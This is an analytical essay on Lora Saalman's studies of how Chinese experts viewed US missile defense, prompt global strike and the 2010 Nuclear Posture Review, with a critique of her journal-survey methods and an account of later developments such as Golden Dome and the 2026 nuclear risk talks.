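# Lora Saalman on Chinese views of US missile defense, prompt global strike and nuclear posture

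## US and Chinese nuclear forces around 2010

Lora Saalman is an American researcher who studies how Chinese experts understand US nuclear and advanced conventional weapons. She has worked at the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center in Beijing, the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies in Honolulu and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Her studies from 2010 to 2017 draw on interviews and large surveys of Chinese-language journals. They repeatedly discuss two US programs, ballistic missile defense and prompt global strike. The first is meant to destroy missiles or their warheads in flight, and the second is meant to hit distant targets with non-nuclear weapons within about an hour. Many of the Chinese experts she read treated the two as parts of one threat to China's nuclear force, which was small in 2010.

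### Retaliation and stability

A state has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. Strategists use the term mutual vulnerability when two states both have this capability and each accepts that the other has it. Mutual vulnerability should lead to strategic stability, in which neither side has the opportunity or the incentive to destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike.

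Defending one's own cities can make war more likely. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, describes the reasoning that a United States open to large-scale attack reassures its nuclear-armed rivals, because a country that cannot protect itself will hesitate to escalate. The institute counters this reasoning by pointing to the spread and improvement of long-range missiles in China, Russia and North Korea.

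Americans and Russians developed these ideas to deal with each other as rough equals. In *China and the U.S. Nuclear Posture Review*, Saalman (2011) pointed out that "stability" often implies a balance between comparable powers, and that no such balance existed between the United States and China.

China's no-first-use policy makes the survival of its weapons even more important. Beijing has declared that it will use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. *China's Nuclear Inventory* (2020), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, records that China has also promised not to use them against states without nuclear weapons or in nuclear-weapon-free zones, but notes that some experts have begun to question the policy. A government that keeps a no-first-use pledge gives up the option of firing its missiles before it loses them, so its deterrent consists of the weapons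 that survive a first strike. The United States has made no equivalent pledge.

### The two arsenals

China does not publish the number of its warheads, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *China's Nuclear Arsenal*, Kulacki (2011) estimated that China had about 155 warheads ready for deployment on six types of land-based missile. Only about 50 of those missiles could reach the continental United States. Kulacki used US sources, Chinese-language books and articles, and interviews with Chinese weapons scientists.

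Weapons described as "ready for deployment" were not necessarily ready to fire. Even in 2020, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, China stored most of its warheads, missiles and launchers separately and would pair them only when preparing a strike, although missile battalions took turns on higher alert. In 2010, China was also fielding the DF-31 and DF-31A, intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers that are harder to find than fixed ones, and developing a missile for a new class of submarine, according to *The U.S.-China Strategic Security Relationship and the Nuclear Posture Review Report* (China Brief, 2010).

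The United States had roughly fifteen times as many long-range missiles as China. The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021) cites State Department figures from July 2009, which put the American force at about 2,000 warheads on some 786 land-based and submarine-launched missiles. These figures exclude bombs and cruise missiles for aircraft, and warheads in reserve.

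Analysts already disagreed about where China's nuclear forces were heading. Kristensen and Norris (2010) reported in *Chinese nuclear forces, 2010* that US intelligence agencies expected China could "more than double" the warheads on missiles able to threaten the United States, to "well over 100", by the mid-2020s. Some American analysts spoke of a Chinese "sprint to parity". In a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Kulacki rejected that phrase as a vast overstatement of the changes under way.

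### What Washington meant by missile defense

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is the part of US missile defense that bears on China's long-range force. It fires interceptors from the ground to destroy warheads by colliding with them as they coast through space, a method called kinetic intercept or hit-to-kill. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, the system is meant to defeat limited attacks from states like North Korea, which Washington considers more likely than China or Russia to act irrationally and therefore harder to deter.

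The Obama administration's Ballistic Missile Defense Review of February 2010 asserted that missile defense technology already gave the United States a reliable defense against limited intercontinental attack. *A Flawed and Dangerous U.S. Missile Defense Plan*, by Lewis and Postol, was among the critiques of the review.

In the official definition, "limited" describes the number of incoming warheads, whoever sends them. It would therefore also cover Chinese retaliation with the few missiles left after an American first strike, which is relevant to what Saalman later heard in Beijing.

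### Prompt global strike, and the turn to gliders

The Defense Department named prompt global strike as a mission in 2003. The Congressional Research Service describes the aim as a conventional weapon that could reach any point on the globe within about an hour, even where the United States had no forces nearby. Chinese authors use the term for a much wider set of weapons.

When US officials discussed prompt global strike, they spoke mostly of terrorists and hostile regional powers. In 2009 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, examined five scenarios that might call for such a weapon. Four involved terrorist groups, weapons of mass destruction hidden in neutral countries, or a rogue state threatening an American ally. In the fifth, a "near-peer competitor" had destroyed a US satellite. China had tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007. The 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review,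 a statement of overall defense strategy, had also listed deeply buried and mobile targets among those the weapons should reach, and countries can protect nuclear missiles by burying them or making them mobile.

Some early supporters wanted conventional warheads to take over part of the nuclear war plan. One industry analyst, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that they could handle 10 to 30 percent of its targets. By about 2008, General Kevin Chilton, the commander of US nuclear forces, saw a smaller role for them as "niche" weapons for a few critical targets, because he believed conventional warheads did not inspire as much fear as nuclear ones.

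The quickest way to build such a weapon was to change the warheads on existing US missiles. In 2006 the Navy proposed arming two of the 24 Trident missiles on each of 12 submarines with four conventional warheads each, 96 in all. The other 22 missiles on each submarine would stay nuclear. Congress refused to fund the plan for fiscal years 2007 and 2008. Among other things, members worried that a foreign government could mistake a conventional Trident for a nuclear one, since the two look the same at launch. Land-based missiles posed another problem. The United States had planned to send them over the North Pole, so they might cross Russia or China on the way to a target farther south, and for many minutes they could seem to be heading there. A government that mistook one for a nuclear missile might retaliate with nuclear weapons. In her 2014 study *Prompt Global Strike*, Saalman writes that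 research moved to boost-glide weapons because of this risk of accidental escalation.

A boost-glide weapon starts on a rocket, which releases an unpowered vehicle that glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Warheads on long-range ballistic missiles fly at least as fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the glider differs from them because it can change course after it leaves the rocket and, in most designs, follows a flatter path. The Air Force expected these features to make a conventional launch recognizable. Its planned Conventional Strike Missile would have climbed only to about 500,000 feet (150 kilometers) and could have steered around third countries. The Air Force also proposed to keep such missiles at coastal bases with no nuclear weapons. Chilton hoped at first for one missile on alert and two spares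 by 2012.

It is doubtful that gliders solved the problem. A National Academy of Sciences study that Congress had paid for concluded in August 2008 that the risk of a misread launch was no reason to abandon the mission. But it also warned that gliders could increase that risk, because an observer cannot work out the target of a glider that keeps turning. It found no "bright line" between nuclear and conventional systems at long range.

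According to the same report, Russia was then the only other nuclear-armed state able to detect and track a US missile launch. Because China could not detect a launch in 2010, it could not mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one before the warhead landed. The American debate about ambiguity therefore addressed a danger that was less pressing for China than for Russia. Officials in both countries also feared that the United States might combine precise conventional weapons with missile defenses and so gain the ability to attack their nuclear forces without using a nuclear weapon. Basing conventional missiles separately or giving advance notice of launches could not resolve this concern.

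### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows why that fear weighs more on a small nuclear power. The figures that follow are invented and describe no real force.

Suppose a state has 50 missiles with one warhead each, and a first strike destroys 90 percent of them. The state launches the five that survive. The attacker fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has an independent 50 percent chance of hitting. A missile gets through only if both interceptors miss, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. The chance that the defense stops all five is 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent, so the chance that at least one warhead gets through is about 76 percent.

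If the attacker also uses conventional strikes to destroy four of the five surviving missiles, the chance of any retaliation drops to 25 percent. The interceptors are no better than before, but they have only one missile to stop.

If the same attacker faces an opponent with 500 missiles, a first strike that destroys 90 percent of them leaves 50. With 40 interceptors, the attacker can fire two shots at each of 20 incoming missiles. About five of those 20 get through, along with the 30 it doesn't shoot at, so around 35 warheads arrive. Destroying four more missiles before they launch lowers the figure to about 31. Against the five surviving missiles of the small arsenal, the 40 interceptors would allow eight shots at each, and the chance that even one warhead arrived would be about 2 percent.

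Missile defense and prompt global strike that barely affect a Russian-sized arsenal's ability to retaliate can remove most of a small state's. An American official thinking of Russia could therefore say sincerely that a few dozen interceptors posed no threat to strategic stability, yet fail to convince anyone in Beijing.

These assumptions are questionable. Interceptor failures are not independent, because a decoy that defeats one interceptor will probably defeat the next. If the second shot always failed whenever the first did, half the missiles would get through, and the chance that at least one of the five arrived would rise to 97 percent. Destroying 90 percent of a force that includes mobile launchers would also be very hard. Even a one-in-four chance of losing a city may be enough to deter a president. Much of the later argument between American and Chinese experts is about whether a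 government should plan for the likely performance of these weapons or for the worst case.

### The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review

The Obama administration published its Nuclear Posture Review (NPR), the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, strategy and forces, on April 6, 2010. The review ranked nuclear terrorism and proliferation as the top dangers. It listed better missile defenses and stronger conventional forces among the developments that let the United States rely less on nuclear weapons. Washington saw this as good for disarmament, but the same programs worried Chinese strategists. SIPRI judged that the review and the New START treaty with Russia would bring only modest reductions in deployed strategic forces.

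The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review said that China's lack of openness about the pace, scope and purpose of its nuclear modernization raised questions about its intentions. It also said that Washington had to maintain "stable strategic relationships with Russia and China". Pairing China with Russia was new enough to attract attention. In 2009, a Council on Foreign Relations task force had asked whether Washington should treat China as a small Russia, to be deterred, or as a large North Korea, to be defended against. China Brief interpreted the 2010 review as choosing the first approach. The missile defense review supports that interpretation, since it described stability with China as no less important than stability with other major powers. However, the United States did not accept mutual vulnerability in either passage. The Nuclear Posture Review offered talks on strategic stability to build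 confidence and reduce mistrust, but it did not define the term for China, as Chinese experts quickly noticed.

The administration also supported non-nuclear prompt global strike for use against regional threats, and said it was looking for a mix of weapons that would not harm the stability of nuclear relations with Russia or China. This statement of intent set no limit on the number of such weapons, just as the passages on China set none on interceptors.

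Saalman counted 36 mentions of China in the 2010 review and wrote that the previous one, which she dates to 2002 and most others to 2001, had barely mentioned it. The contrast supports her point that China was becoming a larger factor in US nuclear planning, but it compares a full public text with one that outsiders knew only in part. Collina noted in *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus* that the 2010 review was the first that the government published in unclassified form. American newspapers reported in March 2002, from leaked passages, that the secret portion of the earlier review named China among seven countries against which the Pentagon should be prepared to use nuclear weapons, with a conflict over Taiwan as one possible occasion. Chinese readers who remembered those reports had little reason to think that American interest in their country began with the 2010 review. The change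 was that Washington now discussed China openly and in the language of stability.

Meanwhile, the weapons programs continued. On April 22, sixteen days after the review appeared, the Pentagon launched its first long-range test glider, the HTV-2, from California on a rocket built from retired nuclear missile stages. Controllers lost contact with the glider nine minutes after liftoff.

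## Strategic stability and missile defense, 2010 to 2013

Saalman began asking Chinese experts about the Nuclear Posture Review soon after it appeared. By July 2010 she had held more than twenty discussions with leading members of China's arms control community and had read the coverage in Chinese media and journals. She presented the results in a talk that month and published *China and the U.S. Nuclear Posture Review* in February 2011. The experts generally considered the review a positive move, according to the Carnegie Endowment's account of the talk. They questioned what Washington meant by strategic stability and whether US weapons programs were compatible with it.

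### An undefined term

Saalman found that the experts agreed "strategic stability" was undefined for China but disagreed about what Washington intended. Optimists pointed to the pairing of China with Russia. They reasoned that the United States had long lived with mutual vulnerability with Russia, so it might now accept the same with China, and might even have stopped listing China as a potential nuclear target. Pessimists thought that Washington still saw China as an adversary and might use the language of stability to preserve its own superiority. Many experts also disliked the comparison with Russia. They did not want China to become a "little Russia" and doubted that the United States would accept vulnerability to a much weaker country.

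The account of the talk gives no numbers for either camp. A semi-official dialogue of about 80 experts and officials, including three Chinese major generals, provides some support for the optimists. Pacific Forum (2019), a think tank in Honolulu, reports that the Chinese at that meeting took the term "strategic stability" as a key sign that Washington was ready to concede mutual vulnerability. They also knew that Americans disagreed about this.

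The term "strategic stability" was also vague outside China policy. Michael Gerson, in the opening chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), wrote that it had never had one accepted definition, even during the Cold War. American officials could therefore have left it undefined without meaning to mislead anyone. The history of the idea also explains why Chinese experts connected it with missile defense. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled how Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary in the 1960s, persuaded the Soviets that missile defenses complemented a pre-emptive attack and undermined stable deterrence. That argument became the basis for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted such defenses. By 2010 Chinese experts were making much the same argument to the United States, which had left the treaty.

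### Trust before transparency

American officials saw openness about nuclear forces as a way to build trust, but Chinese experts told Saalman that trust had to come first and that openness would follow from it.

This disagreement had a military basis. China relied on concealment and mobility to protect a small number of missiles, so details of their numbers and locations could help an attacker destroy most of them. The United States had a much larger force and could reveal its size at little risk. China's secrecy also fed American suspicion, and each government was in effect asking the other to take the first risk.

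Several experts also saw a double standard in the United States planning to modernize its own arsenal while criticizing China for using mobile launchers, decoys and camouflage to make its missiles harder to destroy. The United States was also watching China's nuclear submarines in the South China Sea. Some doubted that Obama's interest in disarmament would continue under the next president, and Saalman concluded that technical cooperation would last longer than speeches.

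Her 2011 paper set out four issues for the two governments to resolve:

1. They should define strategic stability and say what nuclear cooperation would involve. Beijing wanted specific terms, while Washington used broad concepts that were easy to misread.
2. Washington should propose concrete confidence-building measures. The subjects included no first use, advanced conventional weapons, weapons in space, the nuclear protection of US allies, and the "extreme circumstances", possibly over Taiwan, in which the United States might use nuclear weapons.
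3. China should join talks on strategic stability immediately, before new arrangements took shape against its interests. Chinese experts disagreed about when to do so and at what level.
4. The two countries should resume practical cooperation, such as visits between their nuclear laboratories, and could extend it to space debris, missile defense data and a joint radar.

Missile defense, the American program that worried China most, was the hardest subject on this agenda. In her July 2010 talk, Saalman had recommended technological constraints, like those Washington had explored with Moscow, to make the systems less useful against China. The press release for the paper, Carnegie Endowment's *A path toward greater U.S.-China nuclear cooperation* (2011), mentioned only "deeper engagement" on the issue. The Obama administration's Ballistic Missile Defense Review had already offered China a dialogue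 but rejected any negotiated restraints on American defenses.

Talks might not have led to reductions in any case. In *Placing a Renminbi Sign on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Reductions*, Saalman (2013) compared the Chinese ideas of economic interdependence and "comprehensive national power", a measure of political, economic and military strength. Interdependence gave China a reason to value stability and to put growth ahead of an arms race. But Chinese experts argued that China still had too little comprehensive national power to join nuclear negotiations. Saalman thought this excuse was becoming less convincing as China grew richer. Saalman (2011) had already observed that Chinese discussions focused less on the imbalance with the United States than they had between 2000 and 2003. Even so, she expected Chinese experts to conclude that China would lose more than it gained from disarmament.

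Saalman's doubts about disarmament proved sound, but the restraint she attributed to economic priorities did not last. Zhao (2024) reports in *Chinese Nuclear Policy* that US estimates of China's arsenal rose from the low 200s in 2020 to 500 in 2023.

### Two thousand articles on missile defense

Saalman's next study, *China's Evolution on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), relied mainly on published writing, including more than 2,000 articles from Chinese journals. "The China Factor", a longer version published as a chapter in Arbatov and Dvorkin's *Missile Defense* (2013), gives the total as 2,334. She found the articles, dated from 1975 to 2011, largely through the library database of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They came from military newspapers, popular weapons magazines and engineering journals, including some from institutes of the Second Artillery, which then ran China's nuclear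 missiles.

The breadth of this material is valuable, but it makes the totals hard to interpret, because a magazine article about Chinese missiles defeating American aircraft carriers counts the same as a simulation by a military engineer. Saalman divided the articles into strategic and technical without explaining how. She acknowledged that the articles did not necessarily reflect official plans.

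Saalman described three overlapping stages: criticism, countermeasures and conformity. She used "conformity" to mean that China built the same kind of system it had condemned. She hoped for a fourth stage, comity, in which the powers would cooperate.

The early critics wrote mostly about the United States and the Soviet Union. Later authors regarded China as a target too, and few accepted that the American system was meant to defend against Iran or North Korea. In 2007 a military reporter for the Xinhua news agency argued that such a system would be of little use against countries with a few short-range missiles, so it must be meant to counter states with intercontinental missiles, namely China and Russia. His argument was weaker by the time the chapter appeared, because in December 2012 North Korea had put a satellite into orbit using technology that also applies to long-range missiles.

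China remained concerned about US missile defense despite its stated purpose. In early 2013, Saalman moderated a seminar for more than forty Chinese, Russian and American participants. According to the Carnegie Endowment, one American expert there said the system was directed at North Korea but might also affect Chinese retaliation, because Chinese and North Korean missiles would fly along similar paths. The expert added that mobile launchers, submarines, multiple warheads and better decoys would reduce the effect. A Chinese participant said people in China equated missile defense with a search for "absolute security", a phrase Saalman had also found throughout the journals.

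### What Chinese authors learned from Russia

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. Two days later Russia pulled out of START II, a treaty on reducing long-range nuclear weapons. Only a few of the Chinese authors focused on Russia's withdrawal. Far more emphasized that Russia stayed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and could not stop the US missile defense program. They saw Russia as the one country able to maintain a strategic balance with the United States, and reasoned that if even Russia could not hold Washington to a treaty, no country could.

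Obama tried to reassure Moscow by arguing that Russia had enough missiles to overwhelm American defenses. Chinese authors also concluded that this argument did not reassure China, because it had far fewer missiles.

They also studied Russia's technical responses. A 2002 article in *China Aerospace* listed the methods that Russian rocket officers favored. A missile could maneuver as it re-entered the atmosphere, hide the heat of its engine, carry a warhead cooled with liquid nitrogen, or release large numbers of decoys. Decoys are a particular problem for a defense that intercepts warheads in space, because without air resistance a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the interceptor has to tell them apart.

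From 1975 to 2005, most Chinese technical articles dealt with passive countermeasures, including decoys, radar jamming, and spinning a missile to protect it from lasers. From 2002, researchers paid more attention to active ones, especially kinetic intercept, and by 2003 technical articles outnumbered strategic ones. Saalman called this "a pattern of first learning to defeat and then to compete". A country that can build interceptors understands their weaknesses better and may also have more to bargain with.

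Some Chinese strategists gave further reasons for China to build missile defenses. They argued that China was the one recognized nuclear power that "should" have them because it had promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Tang Zhicheng wrote in a weapons magazine that defenses around China's missile bases would make both nuclear and conventional attacks riskier for an enemy, and might allow China to join nuclear reductions earlier. His argument resembles the American case for missile defense, which Chinese authors had rejected for years.

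It is less clear that the American withdrawal caused the change in research. *Chinese Strategic Missile Defense* (MacDonald and Ferguson, 2015) describes how Chinese scientists were already studying kinetic interceptors under 863, a high-technology program the government had started in 1986. The withdrawal may have sped up this work or made it easier to publish.

### The journals as a forecast

China used kinetic intercept to destroy one of its own satellites in 2007. It tested the technique against missiles on January 11, 2010, and again on January 27, 2013. Saalman claimed that anyone who reviewed the technical literature could have anticipated the 2007 and 2010 tests. She considered China "an open book" on missile defense, contrary to its reputation for secrecy.

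The dates fit her claim. Articles on kinetic intercept increased from 2002, the satellite test followed about five years later, and the first missile intercept came three years after that. But she matched the articles to the tests afterward, when she already knew which articles to look for. To judge how well the journals predict tests, one would also need to know how often a similar increase in articles was not followed by a test, which she does not report.

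Some of the papers in Saalman's footnotes may be false alarms. She lists many Chinese papers on laser weapons, but none of the tests she discusses used a laser to destroy its target. Of the six papers on kinetic energy she cites from before the 2007 test, four appear from their titles to be about scattering rods at a target rather than steering a single vehicle into it. Earlier Chinese research on missile defense also failed to produce a workable system. China began a program in 1964 and studied interception, early warning and target recognition until Deng Xiaoping canceled it in 1983.

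The journals were even less useful for predicting what China would hit or when. Saalman noted that the articles preceding the 2007 test rarely mentioned an application. A careful reader in 2006 could have learned that Chinese engineers were working on high-speed collisions, but not that the first target would be a satellite. Saalman also cited the rapid growth in articles on missile defense without comparing it with the growth of Chinese technical publishing overall, which was also rapid in those years.

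China tested its interceptor about a month before one of the two American reviews of 2010 and three months before the other, which also weakens her explanation of the timing. She wrote that a test so close to the reviews' release should be no surprise, since both reaffirmed missile defense. In a footnote to the book chapter, she conceded that the test came first and attributed it to years of research and of watching American policy. She also allowed that technical reasons may have mattered at least as much as political ones.

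The journals do support the narrower claim that many Chinese institutes were developing a capability well before the government acknowledged it, which would be useful to an intelligence analyst. Saalman also made one real forecast when she wrote in August 2012 that new systems and tests were likely "for years to come". China tested again five months later. A second test was not hard to predict after a successful first one, but the forecast has held up, as China's defense ministry has since announced several more midcourse intercept tests, including one in April 2023.

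### What an interceptor test means

Li Bin, a Chinese arms control specialist at Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment, warned against reading too much into the tests. In *What China's Missile Intercept Test Means* (2013), he pointed out a mistake in Xinhua's English report of the January 2013 test. The Chinese text announced a test of interception "technology", but the English version omitted the word, making it seem that China was testing a system it meant to deploy.

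The 2010 test was also far from realistic. According to a leaked US government document that Li cites, China launched the target and the interceptor almost simultaneously. In a real attack the defender would have to detect the missile and work out its path before firing. Li concluded that the engineers were probably checking whether the interceptor could home in on its target.

Li and Saalman explained the tests differently. Saalman emphasized that China could reduce American coercion and strengthen its position in negotiations by showing that it had the technology. Li emphasized the fear of falling behind. He argued that since the Opium Wars, Chinese governments have worried less about any particular enemy than about a gap in technology that an enemy might exploit. On this view, China could learn to intercept missiles and keep the knowledge in reserve. The two explanations are compatible,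 and Saalman did not expect China to match the American system in numbers. But a reader of her work might take the tests as a step toward deployment, while Li thought a decision on deployment was probably years away.

Li saw three options for China: hold the technology in reserve, build a national defense, or defend a few small areas. A national defense made little sense to him because China would need far more interceptors against the American arsenal than the United States needed against China's, and missiles from neighboring countries would arrive with very little warning. Defending command centers and some nuclear missiles would be cheaper and would help China's leaders and weapons survive a first strike, making retaliation more certain.

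Li also thought that China's interceptor tests, even if they looked threatening from Washington, could ease Chinese fears of American missile defenses. Outsiders can count American interceptors and estimate their range, but they do not know how well the interceptors recognize warheads or how often they hit. Washington had little wish to publish its system's weaknesses, so Chinese scientists had to assume the worst. Experience with their own interceptor would allow more realistic estimates. The argument depends on those estimates being reassuring and on political leaders believing them.

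MacDonald and Ferguson found a third motive when they spoke with more than 50 Chinese and American experts in 2014 and 2015. The 2007 test had scattered long-lived debris and brought China worldwide criticism. A missile intercept uses similar technology without leaving such debris, so China could keep improving its anti-satellite weapons under a more acceptable name. One Chinese military official told them that the technology served both purposes "but space is more important". China announced another missile defense test in 2014, which the United States believed was an anti-satellite test.

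They considered it quite possible that China would deploy a small number of interceptors within a few years. Two Chinese officers told them that internal discussions were under way but had not produced a decision. Some academics objected to the cost, and one called missile defense "a hole with no bottom". The later tests show that China kept developing the technology, but not that it chose a national defense over Li's more limited option.

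### Defenses and talks in 2026

Saalman hoped that missile defense cooperation between the United States and Russia would give China a model it could join. But Arbatov and Dvorkin note in the introduction to their book that Russia's president had already declared the talks on a joint European system a failure in November 2011, nine months before her article appeared.

The United States is now planning a much larger defense, the Trump administration's Golden Dome. This layered shield could require thousands of interceptors in orbit that do not yet exist (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Its purposes include stopping "rogue" attacks and attempts to kill the country's leaders, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Li had similarly recommended that China protect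 its own leaders, but with short-range defenses around a few sites. Interceptors in orbit would pass over much of the Earth, so China could not rule out their use against its missiles.

Whether the United States will complete Golden Dome is uncertain. The Pentagon puts the cost at $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office at $1.2 trillion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the program's head has warned it would probably end without additional funding. The physicists Lamb and Grego reject the program in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026).

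China's foreign ministry objected to Golden Dome in May 2025 and accused Washington of seeking absolute security, a charge Saalman had also found in the journals. Golden Dome gives Beijing a reason to keep expanding its arsenal, but it cannot explain the growth between 2020 and 2023, before the program existed.

The two governments have made little progress on the talks that Saalman recommended. For about 15 years, a Pentagon agency paid for unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts. According to CGSR, a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the agency stopped funding them in 2019 after Chinese participation declined and Beijing would not agree to an official dialogue. Officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

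The old disagreement about what should come first has also persisted. According to Zhao (2024), Chinese officials have said increasingly clearly that China and the United States should stabilize their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. In November 2025 China published its first arms control white paper in twenty years, which gave little new detail about its forces. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, cautions that more openness would not necessarily be good, because it could mean China was moving away from a defensive posture.

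On November 19, 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired earlier that year, and Washington was not negotiating a replacement with Russia or China, as Daryl Kimball writes in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

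## Prompt global strike: the 2014 study of Chinese journals

In June 2013, two months after her chapter on missile defense appeared, Saalman had a first draft of a companion study on prompt global strike. She presented it in a Carnegie Endowment talk that November and published it in April 2014 as *Prompt Global Strike: China and the Spear*. American officials had said repeatedly that the new weapons would be a niche capability and not affect the strategic balance with other countries. According to the summary of the talk, Beijing did not fully trust these assurances. Her paper sets out the reasons she found in Chinese journals.

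### Choosing a thousand articles

Saalman searched for the technologies that such weapons need and found more than 4,000 Chinese articles on boost-glide systems, more than 7,000 on hypersonic technology and nearly 27,000 on precision guidance. She examined 1,000 of these, including every article she had found that mentioned prompt global strike and 358 she picked at random from the wider literature on hypersonic and precision technology.

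She compared these totals with the 2,000 or so articles in her missile defense survey, only a third of which dealt with the underlying technology, and concluded that Chinese research related to prompt global strike was far larger. The comparison is unsound because the missile defense articles were all on that subject, while these totals could include unrelated work. An article on precision guidance could be about a guided bomb, and engineers also study hypersonic flow for spacecraft and ordinary ballistic warheads. A paper on steering a hypersonic glider could also be counted in all three totals. If her 1,000 articles contained only the two groups she describes, about 640 mentioned prompt global strike, well below the missile defense figure, although prompt global strike was a much newer subject.

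The mixed sample also makes her percentages hard to use. Nearly half of the studies covered long-range systems. Over a third used the word "optimize", which Saalman took as a sign that Chinese engineers wanted to improve on American designs. But she selected the two groups differently, so the percentages describe neither Chinese engineering in general nor Chinese writing on prompt global strike. Several of the titles she cites also contain "trajectory optimization", a standard term in flight mathematics everywhere. Her quotations are more useful than her counts because they show how particular authors at identifiable institutes reasoned.

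### Shield and spear

The Chinese word *maodun*, meaning "contradiction", combines the characters for spear and shield. Chinese authors applied the image to the United States, with missile defense as the shield and prompt global strike as the spear. Zhou Feng used it in August 2007 in the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper. He called the American pursuit of "absolute security" paranoid and asked whether it would make the United States any safer. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel 2015) explains "absolute security" as securing oneself at the expense of others and so escaping mutual vulnerability.

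The military concern is that China's arsenal is small, so every missile destroyed on the ground leaves one fewer for the interceptors to stop. American designs for prompt global strike had shifted from converted ballistic missiles to gliders and space planes, and then to a possible new submarine-launched missile. Saalman allowed that these shifts might be "calculated or clumsy", but the Chinese authors she read considered them deliberate.

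The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review's plan to rely less on nuclear arms made Chinese experts more suspicious. They argued that nuclear weapons protect countries with weaker conventional forces, so removing these weapons would increase American dominance. On this view, Obama's support for nuclear disarmament suited the United States because it was already building conventional weapons to replace nuclear ones.

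### Space planes and canceled programs

Chinese authors extended the term "prompt global strike" to almost anything fast or precise. Their examples included the X-37B, an unmanned space plane, and the X-51A, an experimental hypersonic cruise missile. Some of the weapons Saalman lists from these articles, such as the Tomahawk cruise missile and the Harpoon anti-ship missile, were neither new nor especially fast.

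They also included programs that Washington had ended, such as the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a space plane that the Pentagon canceled in 1963. In 2012 two researchers at the Beijing Institute of Structural and Environmental Engineering noted that both HTV-2 glider tests had failed and that the Pentagon's research agency did not plan a third. They still thought the United States was unlikely to give up.

Some of the claims were wrong. In December 2011, three authors from China's National University of Defense Technology wrote that the United States had already deployed hypersonic space weapons for prompt global strike and that mutually assured destruction had become "completely ineffective". The United States had deployed no such weapons. Saalman acknowledged that the journals often overestimated American progress. She used them as evidence of what Chinese experts thought Washington intended.

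Saalman predicted that Chinese authors would keep using the term even if the American program was never fully deployed. If Chinese experts take a failed test as a temporary setback and a cancellation as concealment, American restraint will not reassure them.

### Weapons that are easier to use

Much of the concern was about what Chinese authors called "strategic conventional weapons", conventional weapons that can carry out missions once reserved for nuclear ones. The two Beijing researchers described nuclear weapons as "decorative" because nobody could actually use them. The new weapons would be fast and accurate and cause limited damage, so a president might be much more willing to order an attack.

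Chinese articles mentioned many possible targets, including missile launch sites, command centers, national leaders and terrorist training camps. A few suggested that the weapons might carry nuclear warheads. Most expressed concern that the United States would use them early and without nuclear warheads, and that the fighting would then escalate.

Cunningham and Fravel cite a scholar at China's Academy of Military Science who, unlike some other Chinese experts, thought escalation less likely. He reasoned that a conventional weapon can keep a conventional war from turning nuclear if it can achieve the same result as a nuclear one. This is plausible when the target is an air base or a radar, but much less so when it is a nuclear missile, because China might then have to decide whether to use its remaining missiles before it lost them too.

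In a footnote, Saalman says that most of the studies she surveyed did not discuss nuclear weapons. She suggests that the subject was too sensitive, or that the authors were more interested in a new kind of conventional war. She therefore bases her conclusions about China's nuclear posture on a minority of the articles, her conversations with Chinese experts, and her own reasoning.

### From countermeasures to Chinese weapons

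Contributors to the journals discussed better early warning, interception, electronic and cyber interference, and rapid repair after an attack. Most who considered the question doubted that China could detect a glider early or stop it. Second Artillery researchers studied how advanced conventional weapons might be used against their own missile force.

Chinese engineers also wanted their country to build similar weapons. In 1993 one of them warned that China would fall further behind in hypersonic testing unless it took advantage of the economic reforms. Li Bin later cited the same fear of a technology gap to explain China's interceptor tests. Later authors at state aerospace institutes recommended prompt global strike-type weapons as a cheaper and more stable deterrent.

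Saalman saw an important change in the newer papers, which combined engineering with strategy. The older papers on interceptors had rarely mentioned what the technology was for. She attributed the change to strategy departments merging into technical institutes, a trend her contacts with Chinese military researchers confirmed. She expected China to develop these weapons faster than it had missile defenses, and to produce new designs of its own. More than a fifth of the studies she surveyed pointed to unmanned spacecraft and scramjets, engines that burn fuel in a supersonic stream of air, as the next step. China first launched a reusable experimental spacecraft in 2020.

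None of these papers were written by policymakers, and some were written by graduate students. Saalman gave reasonable grounds for studying them anyway. Chinese professors play a large part in choosing their students' dissertation topics, often hold other affiliations, and send many graduates into the nuclear, missile and aerospace programs. China's official defense white papers were also getting shorter, while the technical literature was abundant and showed the direction of research much earlier.

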